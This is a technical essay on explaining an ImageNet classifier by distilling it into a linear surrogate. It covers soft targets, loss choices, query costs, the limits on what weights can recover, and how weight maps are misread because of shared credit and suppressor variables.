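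Elisha and colleagues conclude that saliency methods explain groups of classes more easily than single classes. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, the best method scored 46.2 for explaining a group, 25.1 for one class against another specified class, and 5.4 for one class against the rest of its group. Each score uses a different formula, so the differences are only weak evidence for this conclusion. It is still plausible that the features that identify a dog are easier to locate than those that distinguish a husky from other dogs.

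To contrast "husky" with one named rival, the user labels a probe 1 if "husky" has a higher probability than that rival, whatever the top class is. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, for a photograph of a bull mastiff, the contrast with most of the other 999 classes produced the same map, centred on the dog's face. Only similar breeds, such as the boxer, produced a different one. Merging all the rivals under the label 0 could still do harm, because small changes to a photograph mostly turn the prediction into a similar class, and similar classes are the rivals for which the maps differ. Elisha and colleagues choose the highest-scoring other class in the same group, which is a sensible default.

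In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) show how the importance of visual patterns inside a network changes when two classes are compared. They split a ResNet50's activity into ten recurring patterns and measured how much each one contributed to the gap between the two classes' logits. For beagle against English foxhound, several patterns that strongly supported "beagle" also supported "foxhound", so their effects partly cancelled. One pattern that was moderately important for "beagle" in general strongly favoured the foxhound in this comparison. More patterns clearly favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with it less often. The method needs the network's activations and gradients, but a user with only query access can still train a student on the same logit gap.

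### Turning 1,000 probabilities into two

The student has two outputs and the target classifier has 1,000. Hua and colleagues penalise the distance between the two models' probability distributions, which requires both to have the same length, but they don't explain how they reduce the classifier's 1,000 outputs to two. They also write of distilling "soft logits", so it is unclear whether they used probabilities.

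A soft target that keeps the goldfish probability $p_c$ and puts everything else into $1 - p_c$ can contradict the label. Probe A has the label 1 and a soft target of 0.30, while probe B has the label 0 and a soft target of 0.40. Surrogate methods usually fit the classifier's probability for one given class, as Kleinlein and colleagues describe.

Comparing the predicted class with a single rival $r$ avoids the problem of the diluted remainder, and softmax makes the comparison simple. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

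$$\frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_c - z_r)}}$$

The user thus recovers the gap between the two logits at temperature 1 without ever seeing the logits. The main options give these soft targets for the two probes:

| Reduction | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish against all other classes | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Goldfish against its strongest rival in each probe | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Goldfish against tench only | 0.75 | 0.89 |
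| Goldfish and tench against all other classes | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Only the second row always agrees with the original labels, since its value is above 0.5 exactly when "goldfish" is the top class. But the rival can differ from probe to probe, which gives the student a less regular target to fit. The last two rows need labels that match them. Under the tench contrast, for instance, both probes get a 1. Anyone who reproduces the method should report which reduction they used, because different reductions could produce different maps from identical probes.

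### Access and queries

Labelling a probe requires only the name of the top class. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) assumes even less, a classifier that returns only 0 or 1. With only class names, the user can still train on the hard labels and group classes. Comparing a class with a named rival works for only some probes, because when a third class wins, the user cannot tell which of the two scored higher and has to drop the probe.

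The soft targets require probabilities. *XPROAX* (2021), a surrogate method for text classifiers, uses the full list of probabilities instead of the final decision, as does *AID* (2021), a method for distilling medical prediction services. Some services return only the five most probable classes. If "goldfish" is not among them and the fifth class has probability 0.04, the probability of "goldfish" is at most 0.04, which is usually precise enough.

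The reconstruction check and a pilot of 200 probes raise the count from 1,001 queries per photograph to 1,202, so explaining 50 photographs takes about 60,000. A genetic search like LORE's uses far more, up to 10,000 queries for a single explanation with two populations of 500 over ten generations.

Saving the classifier's complete response to every probe lets the user switch from single breeds to "dog", or from all rivals to one, and retrain the student without querying the classifier again, but a new photograph always needs new probes.

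Queries can also expose private data. A hospital that explains one scan this way uploads about 1,000 variants of it to someone else's server. *AID* lists this risk alongside the cost, and reduces both by choosing which queries to send. It trains a second model to predict where the surrogate and the black box disagree, because checking directly would take a query, and then samples from that region. In re-label distillation, the user could likewise generate 10,000 probes with the VAE, which needs no queries, and send only those that a first student classifies with the least confidence. These probes do not represent the whole neighbourhood, so the user should set aside a random batch to measure fidelity.

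## Training the linear model on probabilities and labels together

Each probe now has a soft target and a label, and the linear student has to fit both. Hua and colleagues write the student's weighted sum of pixel values as

$$y = x \cdot m$$

where $x$ is an image as a list of 150,528 pixel values and $m$ is a list of as many weights. Hua and colleagues also describe the student as a two-class model with a probability for each class, which takes one more step. A softmax over two classes depends only on the difference between their scores, so a single set of weights $w$ is enough:

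$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the student's probability that a probe is "kept". The published formula omits the intercept $b$. Without $b$, an image whose pixel values are all zero gets $p = 0.5$ whatever the weights are, and training has to distort the weights to compensate.

### The published loss

Training looks for the weights that minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the student fits the probes. The loss in the paper's method section is

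$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 0.7\,\lVert P_S(x'_i) - P_T(x'_i)\rVert_2 + 0.3\,\lVert f_S(x'_i) - y'_i\rVert_1$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the student's and the classifier's probabilities, $f_S$ is the student's "prediction" and $y'_i$ is the label. The first term uses the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The second uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences.

A few paragraphs earlier, Hua and colleagues give a different loss, with cross-entropy for both terms and no weights. For a target $t$ and an output $p$, cross-entropy is

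$$-t \ln p - (1 - t)\ln(1 - p)$$

The loss is smallest when $p = t$. When the target $t$ is 1, the loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. Hua and colleagues do not explain the change, so it is unclear which loss produced their maps.

The symbol $f_S$ is ambiguous too. In the labelling rule, the matching symbol for the target classifier means its top class. If $f_S$ also means a class, 0 or 1, then the label term is either 0 or 0.3 for each probe, and a tiny change in the weights almost never alters it. The label term would then have no effect on gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The labels can guide training only if $f_S$ varies smoothly with the weights, so the calculations below use $p$ for $f_S$.

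### One probe under each loss

Probe A from the labelling step has a soft target of 0.30 for "goldfish" against all other classes and a label of 1. The classifier's two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.70, and the student's are $p$ and $1 - p$. Both pairs of entries differ by $|p - 0.30|$, so the Euclidean distance between the two distributions is $\sqrt{2}\,|p - 0.30|$.

With the L2 norm as published, the loss for this probe is

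$$0.7\sqrt{2}\,|p - 0.30| + 0.3\,(1 - p)$$

Raising $p$ above 0.30 increases the probability term by $0.7\sqrt{2} \approx 0.99$ per unit and decreases the label term by only 0.3 per unit. Lowering $p$ below 0.30 increases both terms. The minimum is therefore at exactly $p = 0.30$, the same as without the label.

Many implementations would square the distance, because the square is easier to minimise. The loss becomes

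$$0.7 \times 2\,(p - 0.30)^2 + 0.3\,(1 - p)$$

The slope of the combined loss is $2.8\,(p - 0.30) - 0.3$, which is zero at $p = 0.30 + 0.3/2.8$, or about 0.41. The label now raises the student's prediction above 0.30, because squared distance increases very little near its minimum.

With cross-entropy for both terms and the weights 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is

$$-0.7\,\big[0.30\ln p + 0.70\ln(1-p)\big] - 0.3\ln p = -0.51\ln p - 0.49\ln(1-p)$$

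This is the cross-entropy for a single target of 0.51, so the minimum is at $p = 0.51$.

| Loss | Best output for probe A |
|---|---|
| L2 distance plus absolute label error | 0.30 |
| Squared L2 distance plus absolute label error | 0.41 |
| Cross-entropy, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy, equal weights | 0.65 |

The classifier still ranked "goldfish" first for probe A, but only the two versions with cross-entropy gave a student output above 0.5, the "kept" side. Even with cross-entropy, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 still put the output below 0.5 for a kept probe whose soft target is below about 0.29. Using the strongest rival for the soft target avoids the conflict, since the target is then above 0.5 for every kept probe.

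The cross-entropy result is a weighted average, $0.7 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.51$. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) trains on such an average as a single target and tunes the proportion for each model on a validation sample. Using squared error for both terms also gives 0.51. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) uses this squared-error form for linear regression, with a weight it calls the imitation parameter.

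Cross-entropy also corrects large errors faster during training. Suppose the student outputs 0.01 for a probe whose target is 0.90. Under cross-entropy, the size of the gradient with respect to the student's score $w \cdot x + b$ is the difference between output and target, 0.89. Under the squared distance, the gradient also contains the factor $p(1 - p)$, which is about 0.01 here, and its size is only 0.035, so the score would change about 25 times more slowly.

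### When the label still has an effect

Under the unsquared L2 loss, the label cannot move a probe that the student is able to fit on its own. It can tip the balance when the student has to compromise between probes. Suppose two kept probes have soft targets of 0.30 and 0.45, but the student has to give both the same output. The loss is

$$0.99\,\big(|p - 0.30| + |p - 0.45|\big) + 0.6\,(1 - p)$$

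When $p$ is between 0.30 and 0.45, the first part stays at about 0.15, because moving $p$ towards one target moves it away from the other by the same amount. Without the labels, every value in this range would be equally good. The label part falls as $p$ rises, so the best output is 0.45.

If no probe is a weighted sum of the others, a student with 150,528 weights can produce any set of outputs on 1,000 probes, so it doesn't have to fit one probe worse to fit another better. A student trained to the minimum of the unsquared loss would then match every soft target, regardless of the labels.

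In practice, several things can limit how closely the student fits its training targets. The user may penalise large weights or stop the training early. The probes may also vary less than their number suggests, since they all come from 500 latent coordinates. If the decoder were exactly linear near the photograph, every probe would be a combination of 501 images: the reconstruction and one direction of change per coordinate. The student could then set only 501 outputs independently. Real decoders are not linear, but if the departures from linearity are small, the student needs very large weights to make use of them.

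### What the probabilities add

Soft targets capture changes in probability that don't change the label. For example, *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that high probabilities for several classes suggest that an image is close to the boundary between them.

There is also a statistical argument for training on probabilities. In *Why distillation helps*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) consider ordinary training data, where an ambiguous image has true class probabilities but the data set records only one label, as if drawn at random. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.7, a student that outputs 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 when the recorded label is "cat" and 1.20 when it isn't. Training on the true probability replaces these two possible losses with their weighted average, 0.61. Menon and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected training loss unchanged and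 never increases its variance, and they show that lower variance tightens the guarantee on how well the student does on new data.

Their proof does not carry over directly to the probes. The user computes the kept and shifted labels from the classifier's output, so a given probe always gets the same label, and Menon and colleagues note that the advantage vanishes when labels are deterministic. The labels here lose information through thresholding instead. Probes at 0.49 and 0.51 against the strongest rival get opposite labels, while probes at 0.51 and 0.99 get the same one.

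A rough calculation gives the size of this loss. Suppose the log-odds of "goldfish" against its strongest rival follow a bell curve across the probes, and each pixel is only weakly related to them. Replacing the log-odds with 0 or 1 multiplies every pixel's correlation with the target by

$$\frac{\varphi(c)}{\sqrt{s\,(1 - s)}}$$

where $s$ is the share of shifted probes and $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. The number of probes needed for a given precision grows with the inverse square of this factor. If half the probes shifted, 1,000 labels are worth about 637 soft targets. If 20% shifted, they are worth about 490, and if 1% shifted, about 72. Soft targets are therefore most valuable when the noise scale was badly chosen and the labels are lopsided.

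*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) suggests that the gain from soft targets may be small. They analysed a linear two-class student trained on the outputs of another linear classifier, with data from two overlapping clouds of points. Soft targets beat hard ones mainly when data were scarce or the original labels had few errors. Both conditions hold for re-label distillation, which has 1,000 probes for 150,528 weights and no labelling errors. But in the error-free case, distillation improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points even where it helped most. However, they measured accuracy on new points, while a map depends on the individual weights, which can differ considerably between two students with nearly the same accuracy.

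*Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) offers another explanation, which is that the teacher's outputs reduce the random error caused by using only a small batch of examples in each training step. This matters little for a student with 1,000 probes, because every step can use all of them.

The quality of the teacher's probabilities matters less here than in ordinary distillation. Menon and colleagues trained ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used each one to teach an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable and the student got worse. In re-label distillation, the goal is to reproduce the classifier's probabilities, so an overconfident probability is still the correct target.

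However, overconfidence does waste information. If most kept probes have soft targets between 0.99 and 0.999, the targets barely differ from the labels. The user can spread them out by converting each soft target $q$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, dividing by a temperature and converting back. At a temperature of 4, targets of 0.99 and 0.999 become 0.76 and 0.85. When Liu and colleagues distilled networks into decision trees, they trained on the logits themselves, because very small probabilities have almost no effect on the cross-entropy. For a linear student, fitting the log-odds is an ordinary least-squares problem, but extreme values then dominate the fit. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 counts as much as the difference between 0.5 and 0.91, although it gives little information about where the prediction changes.

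### What the labels add

A hard label shows which side of the decision boundary an image is on. When the soft target is the probability of "goldfish" against all other classes together, the boundary has no fixed value. Probe A could therefore keep the label "goldfish" at 0.30 while probe B lost it at 0.40, and only the hard label in the target shows that B crossed the boundary.

When the soft target compares "goldfish" with its strongest rival, the label adds no information, since it is 1 exactly when the soft target exceeds 0.5. But under cross-entropy, the student fits $0.7q + 0.3y'$, where $q$ is the soft target and $y'$ is the label, so the combined target jumps by 0.3 where $q$ crosses 0.5. Probe A's target moves from 0.60 to 0.72 and probe B's from 0.47 to 0.33, which triples the gap between them. This puts more weight on classifying such probes correctly, so a student that cannot fit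 every target will match the classifier's probabilities less closely.

The weights 0.7 and 0.3 can be interpreted in Bayesian terms. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the teacher's probabilities as prior information about the student's output and the label as a new observation. The prior then counts as $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.33, earlier observations. For probe A, 30% of these were "kept" and the label adds one more "kept", so the combined estimate is $(0.7 + 1)/3.33$, again 0.51. But this interpretation assumes that the label is separate evidence. In re-label distillation, the label comes from the same output as the soft target, so combining them counts some of the evidence twice.

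The good reasons researchers have found for mixing hard and soft targets in other settings mostly don't apply here. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that combining a teacher's hard label with a student's soft prediction can beat either one alone, within a certain range of label noise. The kept and shifted labels have no such noise, because they are by definition what the classifier predicted.

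Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, found that language models trained on a mixture of soft targets and hard labels consistently beat those trained on soft targets alone. They attributed the gain to hard labels making the student more cautious where only one word will do. This caution matters because a language model continues from its own earlier words, so one bad word can spoil the rest. A linear student makes a single prediction for each image, so its errors can't build up in this way. Wang and colleagues also found that hard labels made the student match the teacher's probabilities less well during training. They accepted this because they wanted better text, but the purpose of an explanation is to match the teacher.

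### What a linear student can recover

Even with perfect targets, the number of probes limits what the student can learn. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, worked out exactly how for the case where the teacher is linear too. Their teacher has weights $w_*$ and provides the soft target $1/(1 + e^{-w_* \cdot x})$ for each of $n$ examples with $d$ features. The student starts with all its weights at zero and minimises the cross-entropy by gradient descent with very small steps. With the examples as the columns of a matrix $X$, its weights approach

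$$\hat{w} = \begin{cases} w_*, & n \ge d \\ X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w_*, & n < d \end{cases}$$

The student recovers the teacher's weights exactly if there are at least as many examples as features. If there are fewer, it recovers only the projection of those weights onto the span of the examples, which is the weighted sum of the examples closest to the teacher's weights.

An example with three pixels and two probes shows what the projection does. Let the teacher's weights be $(2, -1, 3)$ and the probes $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. The student learns the weights $(0.5, 0.5, 3)$. It gives both probes the same scores as the teacher, 1 and 3, and gets the third weight right. But the first two pixels have the same value in each probe, so the student can learn only the sum of their weights, which it splits evenly. The image $(1, 0, 0)$ therefore scores 2 with the teacher and 0.5 with the student.

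The reason lies in how gradient descent updates the weights. Each step adds

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i - p_i)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $t_i$ the target and $p_i$ the student's current output. Every update is a weighted sum of the examples, so weights that start at zero can never leave their span. Re-label distillation uses 1,000 probes in 150,528 dimensions, so the student can learn in at most 0.7% of the possible directions, which limits what a map can show.

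Many sets of weights fit the examples equally well when $n < d$, and Phuong and Lampert tested whether gradient descent finds a good one. They trained students on 100 images of handwritten zeros and ones with 784 pixels each, then added random weights in directions that the images did not cover. All these students fitted the 100 images perfectly, but those with larger additions generally disagreed with the teacher more often on new images.

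The starting weights therefore matter. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves that a linear student starting from weights $w_0$ instead of zero learns the projection of $w_* - w_0$ onto the span of its training inputs. Directions outside that span keep their initial values. Deep-learning software commonly starts a linear layer with small random weights, so with 1,000 probes and no penalty on the weights, more than 99% of the directions would still contain that random noise after training, and it would appear in the map.

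Phuong and Lampert also prove that with soft targets, an additional example never increases the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. Hard-label training has no such guarantee. Its weights also grow for as long as training runs if the student can separate the two labels perfectly, as it usually can with so many weights. In that case, doubling all the weights moves every output closer to its label and lowers the cross-entropy. Soft targets strictly between 0 and 1 prevent this growth, as does mixing them with the labels.

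A deep network has no weights $w_*$ for the student to recover, and Fang and colleagues point out that analysis of a structured case does not directly extend to broader classes of models. The argument about the span still holds because it concerns only the student. If the probes are linearly independent, gradient descent from zero converges to $X(X^\top X)^{-1}g$, where $g$ lists the log-odds of the targets. These are the smallest weights that fit every probe. Checking whether they also describe the classifier between those probes requires new ones.

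### A training procedure

Hua and colleagues do not name an optimiser, a weight penalty or a stopping rule. The procedure below uses fairly standard choices for all three.

1. **Split the probes.** Of 1,000 probes, use 700 for training and 150 to choose the settings. Put the last 150 aside to measure fidelity once everything is fixed.
2. **Centre the pixels.** Subtract the average training probe from every probe. All the probes resemble the photograph, so without this step the early updates can add a faint copy of the photograph to the weights, whatever the classifier responds to.
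3. **Set the intercept.** Compute the combined target $0.7q + 0.3y'$ for each training probe and set $b$ to the log-odds of the average. An average of 0.70 gives $b = \ln(0.70/0.30)$, or about 0.85. Takanami and colleagues found that a penalty on the weights alone makes the intercept too influential when the classes are unbalanced, so that the student assigns nearly everything to one class. In their repeated distillation, fixing the intercept early improved both the intercept and the direction of the weights.
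4. **Start the weights at zero**, and minimise the cross-entropy against the combined targets plus a ridge penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, which discourages large weights. The solution is a weighted sum of the training probes, so the computer needs to find only 700 coefficients instead of 150,528 weights. This takes seconds on an ordinary laptop.
5. **Choose the penalty on the held-out probes.** Try values of $\lambda$ that differ by factors of ten. During each run, measure the cross-entropy against the soft targets of the 150 probes reserved for choosing settings, and keep the weights from the step where it was lowest. If it rises from the start, the student is learning nothing that carries over to new probes, and no choice of $\lambda$ will produce a trustworthy map.
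6. **Compare the mixing weights.** Train the student on soft targets only, on labels only, and on the mixture, recomputing the intercept each time. The three losses are on different scales, so compare the students by their error on the held-out soft targets and their agreement with the held-out labels.

Hua and colleagues report no comparison between the mixture and soft targets alone, and they give no reason for choosing weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The comparison requires no further queries. If the mixture predicts the held-out labels no better, the user can drop the labels from the loss and have one fewer setting to justify.

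## Reading the weights as a map

Training produces 150,528 weights, three for each pixel, but a saliency map needs one score per pixel. Hua and colleagues write that the weights measure how much each pixel contributed to the prediction, and that locating the salient features on the image gives the explanation. They do not say how they combine the three colour channels, or whether they keep the signs, multiply the weights by the pixel values, or smooth the result.

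### From three weights to one score

Two made-up pixels show how much these choices matter. One is an orange pixel on the fish, with red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and weights of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. The other is a highlight on the glass, with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 in all three channels.

| Rule | Fish pixel | Glass pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 0 | 0.30 |
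| Sum of absolute weights | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Largest absolute weight | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sum of weight times value | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The plain sum gives the effect of brightening all three channels equally. It misses the fish pixel, where the student responds to colour, because the positive red weight cancels the negative green and blue ones. *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation* (Luo, Barut and Jin, 2021) estimates the weights for each channel separately and adds up their absolute values. This keeps the colour effects and is probably the best default.

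A negative weight means that darkening the pixel raises the student's score for "goldfish", not that the pixel is evidence against that class. For a black dog on snow, most of the weights on the dog could be negative, and a map of only positive weights would then omit most of the dog. The signs of LIME's weights are easier to interpret because its inputs record whether a region is present or covered, so a positive weight means that the region supports the prediction.

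Multiplying each weight by its pixel value splits the student's score $w \cdot x$ into one contribution per pixel value. Gotsopoulos (2018), writing about brain scans, lists the weights and this product as the two typical displays for linear classifiers, and notes that there is no rule of thumb for extracting such maps. The product depends on the scale chosen for the pixel values, which is arbitrary. If black is 0, the black dog contributes nothing. If the same pixels run from −1 to 1, black is −1 and the dog contributes a great deal, even though the student can be adjusted to the new scale without changing its predictions.

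Multiplying the absolute weight by the pixel's standard deviation across the probes gives a more useful map. A weight of 10 on a pixel that typically varies by 0.001 moves the score by 0.01, while a weight of 0.5 on a pixel that varies by 0.1 moves it by 0.05. This map doesn't depend on where the pixel scale starts.

Smoothing has to come before taking the absolute value if its purpose is to remove noise. Averaging independent noise over a 7 by 7 square reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 0.14, because positive and negative errors cancel. If the user takes absolute values first, the same noise averages about 0.80 everywhere. However, smoothing first also cancels genuine weights of opposite sign on the two sides of an edge.

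### Why 1,000 probes cannot fix the weights

Each probe gives one equation for the weights, so 1,000 probes leave at least 149,528 independent ways to change the weights without changing the student's output on any probe. The training procedure determines which of the equally well-fitting sets of weights becomes the map.

Gradient descent from zero gives a weighted sum of the training probes, as in Phuong and Lampert's theorem. With a ridge penalty, the multipliers have a simple form. If training minimises the average cross-entropy plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, the solution satisfies

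$$w = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i - p_i)\,x_i$$

where $t_i$ is the target for probe $i$ and $p_i$ is the student's output. The map is literally a sum of pictures, each multiplied by the student's remaining error on it. If the VAE blurs away the fish's scales in every probe, no weighted sum of the probes can contain them, even if the classifier depends on them. A generator that paints crisp scales can produce a map with crisp scales for the same classifier. The sharpness of a map is therefore no evidence of its accuracy.

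The sum can also contain a copy of the photograph. Take a student with no intercept and all weights at zero, so that it outputs 0.5 for every probe. The first step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, sets the weights to

$$\eta\left[(\bar{t} - 0.5)\,\bar{x} + \mathrm{Cov}(t, x)\right]$$

Here $\bar{t}$ is the average target, $\bar{x}$ is the average probe, and $\mathrm{Cov}(t, x)$ contains each pixel's covariance with the target. The first term is a multiple of the average probe, which looks like a blurry version of the photograph, and shuffling the targets among the probes would not change it. If the average target is 0.70 and a pixel's average value is 0.5, the first term is 0.1 at that pixel. If the target has a standard deviation of 0.2, the pixel has one of 0.05, and their correlation is 0.3, the second term is 0.003. The first term is then more than 30 times as large as the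 second, which carries the information about the classifier.

If the student has no intercept, later steps shrink the copy but do not remove it, because the weights alone must reproduce the average score. Centring the pixels, as in the training procedure above, removes the copy. Training an unpenalised intercept to its optimum also removes it, because the errors $t_i - p_i$ in the ridge solution then add up to zero. The preprocessing commonly used for ImageNet networks does not remove the copy, because it subtracts the same average colour everywhere and leaves the fish in place.

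Hua and colleagues' formula has no intercept, and they do not mention centring. They report that their maps mark the target object accurately and leave out some of the irrelevant background. A copy of the average probe could look similar, particularly for a bright object on a dark background. The paper gives too little detail to tell how much the average probe contributed to the maps.

### What the probes can determine

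Near the photograph, the decoder behaves roughly like a linear function. Let $u$ be the list of 500 latent changes for a probe, $x_0$ the reconstruction without noise, and $J$ a matrix with one column for each latent coordinate, which records how every pixel value changes when that coordinate increases by one unit. The student's score is then

$$w \cdot x + b \approx w \cdot x_0 + b + (J^{\top}w)\cdot u$$

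The weights affect how the score varies across the probes only through $J^{\top}w$, a list of 500 numbers. Each number is the effect on the score of moving along one latent direction. A thousand probes are enough to estimate these 500 effects, but the effects do not determine the individual pixels' weights.

Suppose one latent coordinate fades the fish, lowering 20,000 pixel values by 0.1 each, and the classifier's log-odds fall by 2. To match this fall, the student's weights on those values must sum to 20. If no other direction distinguishes between the values, gradient descent gives each one a weight of 0.001. But the classifier might depend on only 200 values around the eye, with a weight of 0.1 each. Those weights also sum to 20, so both sets predict the same fall.

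A user can avoid pixel weights by training the student on the latent changes instead. The student then has 501 parameters, including the intercept. 700 training probes can determine them, but a ridge penalty is still advisable because 700 is not many more than 501. To display the result, the user moves the latent vector a little way in the direction that raises the score, decodes it, and subtracts the image decoded after the opposite move. The picture shows a combination of changes that the generator can make and does not isolate single pixels.

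### Shared credit

In the simplest case, two pixels always vary together and the classifier uses only pixel 1, with a weight of 2. The training data then determine only the sum of the student's weights, $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. As in the earlier example with three pixels, the student splits this sum evenly, into weights of 1 and 1. The map therefore marks both pixels as equally important, though pixel 2 has no effect on the classifier's output.

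The split is uneven if one pixel varies more than the other. If pixel 2 always changes three times as much as pixel 1 in the probes, the weights must satisfy $w_1 + 3w_2 = 2$, and the smallest weights that do are 0.2 and 0.6. Pixel 2 then gets three times the weight of pixel 1, even though the classifier uses only pixel 1. In the same way, a bowl rim that changes a lot whenever the fish fades slightly could dominate a map.

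More probes from the same generator don't help. The user needs an image in which one pixel changes without the other. For real photographs, this means covering or inpainting only the rim.

### Suppressor variables

Another kind of misleading weight would remain even with unlimited probes and no pixels locked together. Let pixel A lie on the fish and pixel B on the gravel. The brightness $d$ of the scene affects both, while the orange signal $s$ appears only in A:

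$$A = s + d, \qquad B = d$$

To predict the score $s$, the best weights are +1 for A and −1 for B, since $A - B = s$. The gravel (B) gets a weight as large in magnitude as the fish (A), although B is unrelated to the score. B helps only by removing the brightness from A, which makes it a suppressor variable.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the same case with a heartbeat contaminating a brain recording. They also construct an example in which the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel without any class information as to the informative one. Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ of the inputs and divide by the variance of the output:

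$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

If $s$ and $d$ are independent with variance 1, A has variance 2, B has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Then

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output variance is 1, so the scores are 1 for the fish and 0 for the gravel.

In their simulations, which used 100 data sets of 1,000 measurements from a grid of 64 channels, the raw weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. A sparse penalty raised this to 0.65 and a ridge penalty to 0.76. After the covariance transform, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all the classifiers.

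One pass over the probes is enough to compute $\Sigma_x w$, because entry $j$ is the covariance between pixel value $j$ and the student's output. This avoids computing the full covariance matrix, which would have about 23 billion entries for an image.

The student may be unnecessary. Haufe and colleagues prove that with ordinary least squares, the transformed weights are proportional to the covariance between each input and the target. The same holds for any student that reproduces every training target exactly, because its outputs are the targets. With hard labels, the covariance map is proportional to the average kept probe minus the average shifted probe, which takes only a few lines of code to compute. Kim and colleagues' FreeMCG also computes a covariance map, using the classifier's logits and no surrogate.

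### Weights or covariances

The covariance map has an advantage with so few probes because two students with the same outputs on the probes have exactly the same map, even if their weights differ in directions the probes don't constrain. In the first shared-credit example, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give the two pixels equal scores. Random starting weights in directions along which the probes never vary don't affect the map either.

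But equal scores are wrong if the user wants to know which pixel the classifier uses. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate brain processes that occur together. Similarly, a covariance map cannot separate a fish from a bowl rim that always fades with it.

The right display depends on what the user wants to know. The weights estimate how the output changes when one pixel changes and the others stay fixed. If a developer wants to know whether darker gravel would alter the prediction, and the classifier really computes $A - B$, then the gravel's weight of −1 is correct and its covariance of 0 is misleading. The covariance is the right display for someone who wants to see where the goldfish signal appears in the image.

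In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) take the stricter position that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target the model was trained to predict. They argue that common uses of explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, depend on this. A radiologist might dismiss a good cancer classifier because its map highlights healthy tissue, when the classifier uses that tissue only to correct for something else. They name lighting and weather as likely suppressors in photographs. They also point out that if the features were independent, the same weights would mean something quite different, because the model would be adding up separate pieces of evidence.

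Their argument is strong for a user who wants to learn about tumours or goldfish from the classifier, but weaker for someone testing the classifier itself. A developer needs to know if the classifier uses the gravel to correct for lighting, because it can then fail when the gravel changes.

Later analyses found that suppressors mislead most standard explanation methods. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a two-feature problem in which feature 1 contains the signal and both features contain correlated noise. With noise correlation $c$ and noise standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best classifier's weights have the ratio

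$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

For $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the ratio is about −1.01, so the useless feature gets slightly more weight than the useful one. LIME would give about the same weights, since its local fit to a linear model approximately recovers that model. Removing features and measuring the loss of accuracy also assigns importance to the suppressor. The methods that gave it exactly zero importance, including the covariance transform, all used the statistics of the data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already reported poor results for many popular methods on simulated data of this type.

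Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, applied the transform to local surrogates. Their method, PatternLocal, takes the weights from a method such as LIME and computes the covariances over real training images, giving more influence to images near the one in question. In their toy example, two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a distractor $d$ produce three features:

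$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The classifier depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$. At $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the local linear weights for the first feature, the second feature and the distractor are proportional to 1, 2 and 1, so the distractor is weighted as heavily as the first feature. The transform changes the scores to 1, 2 and 0.

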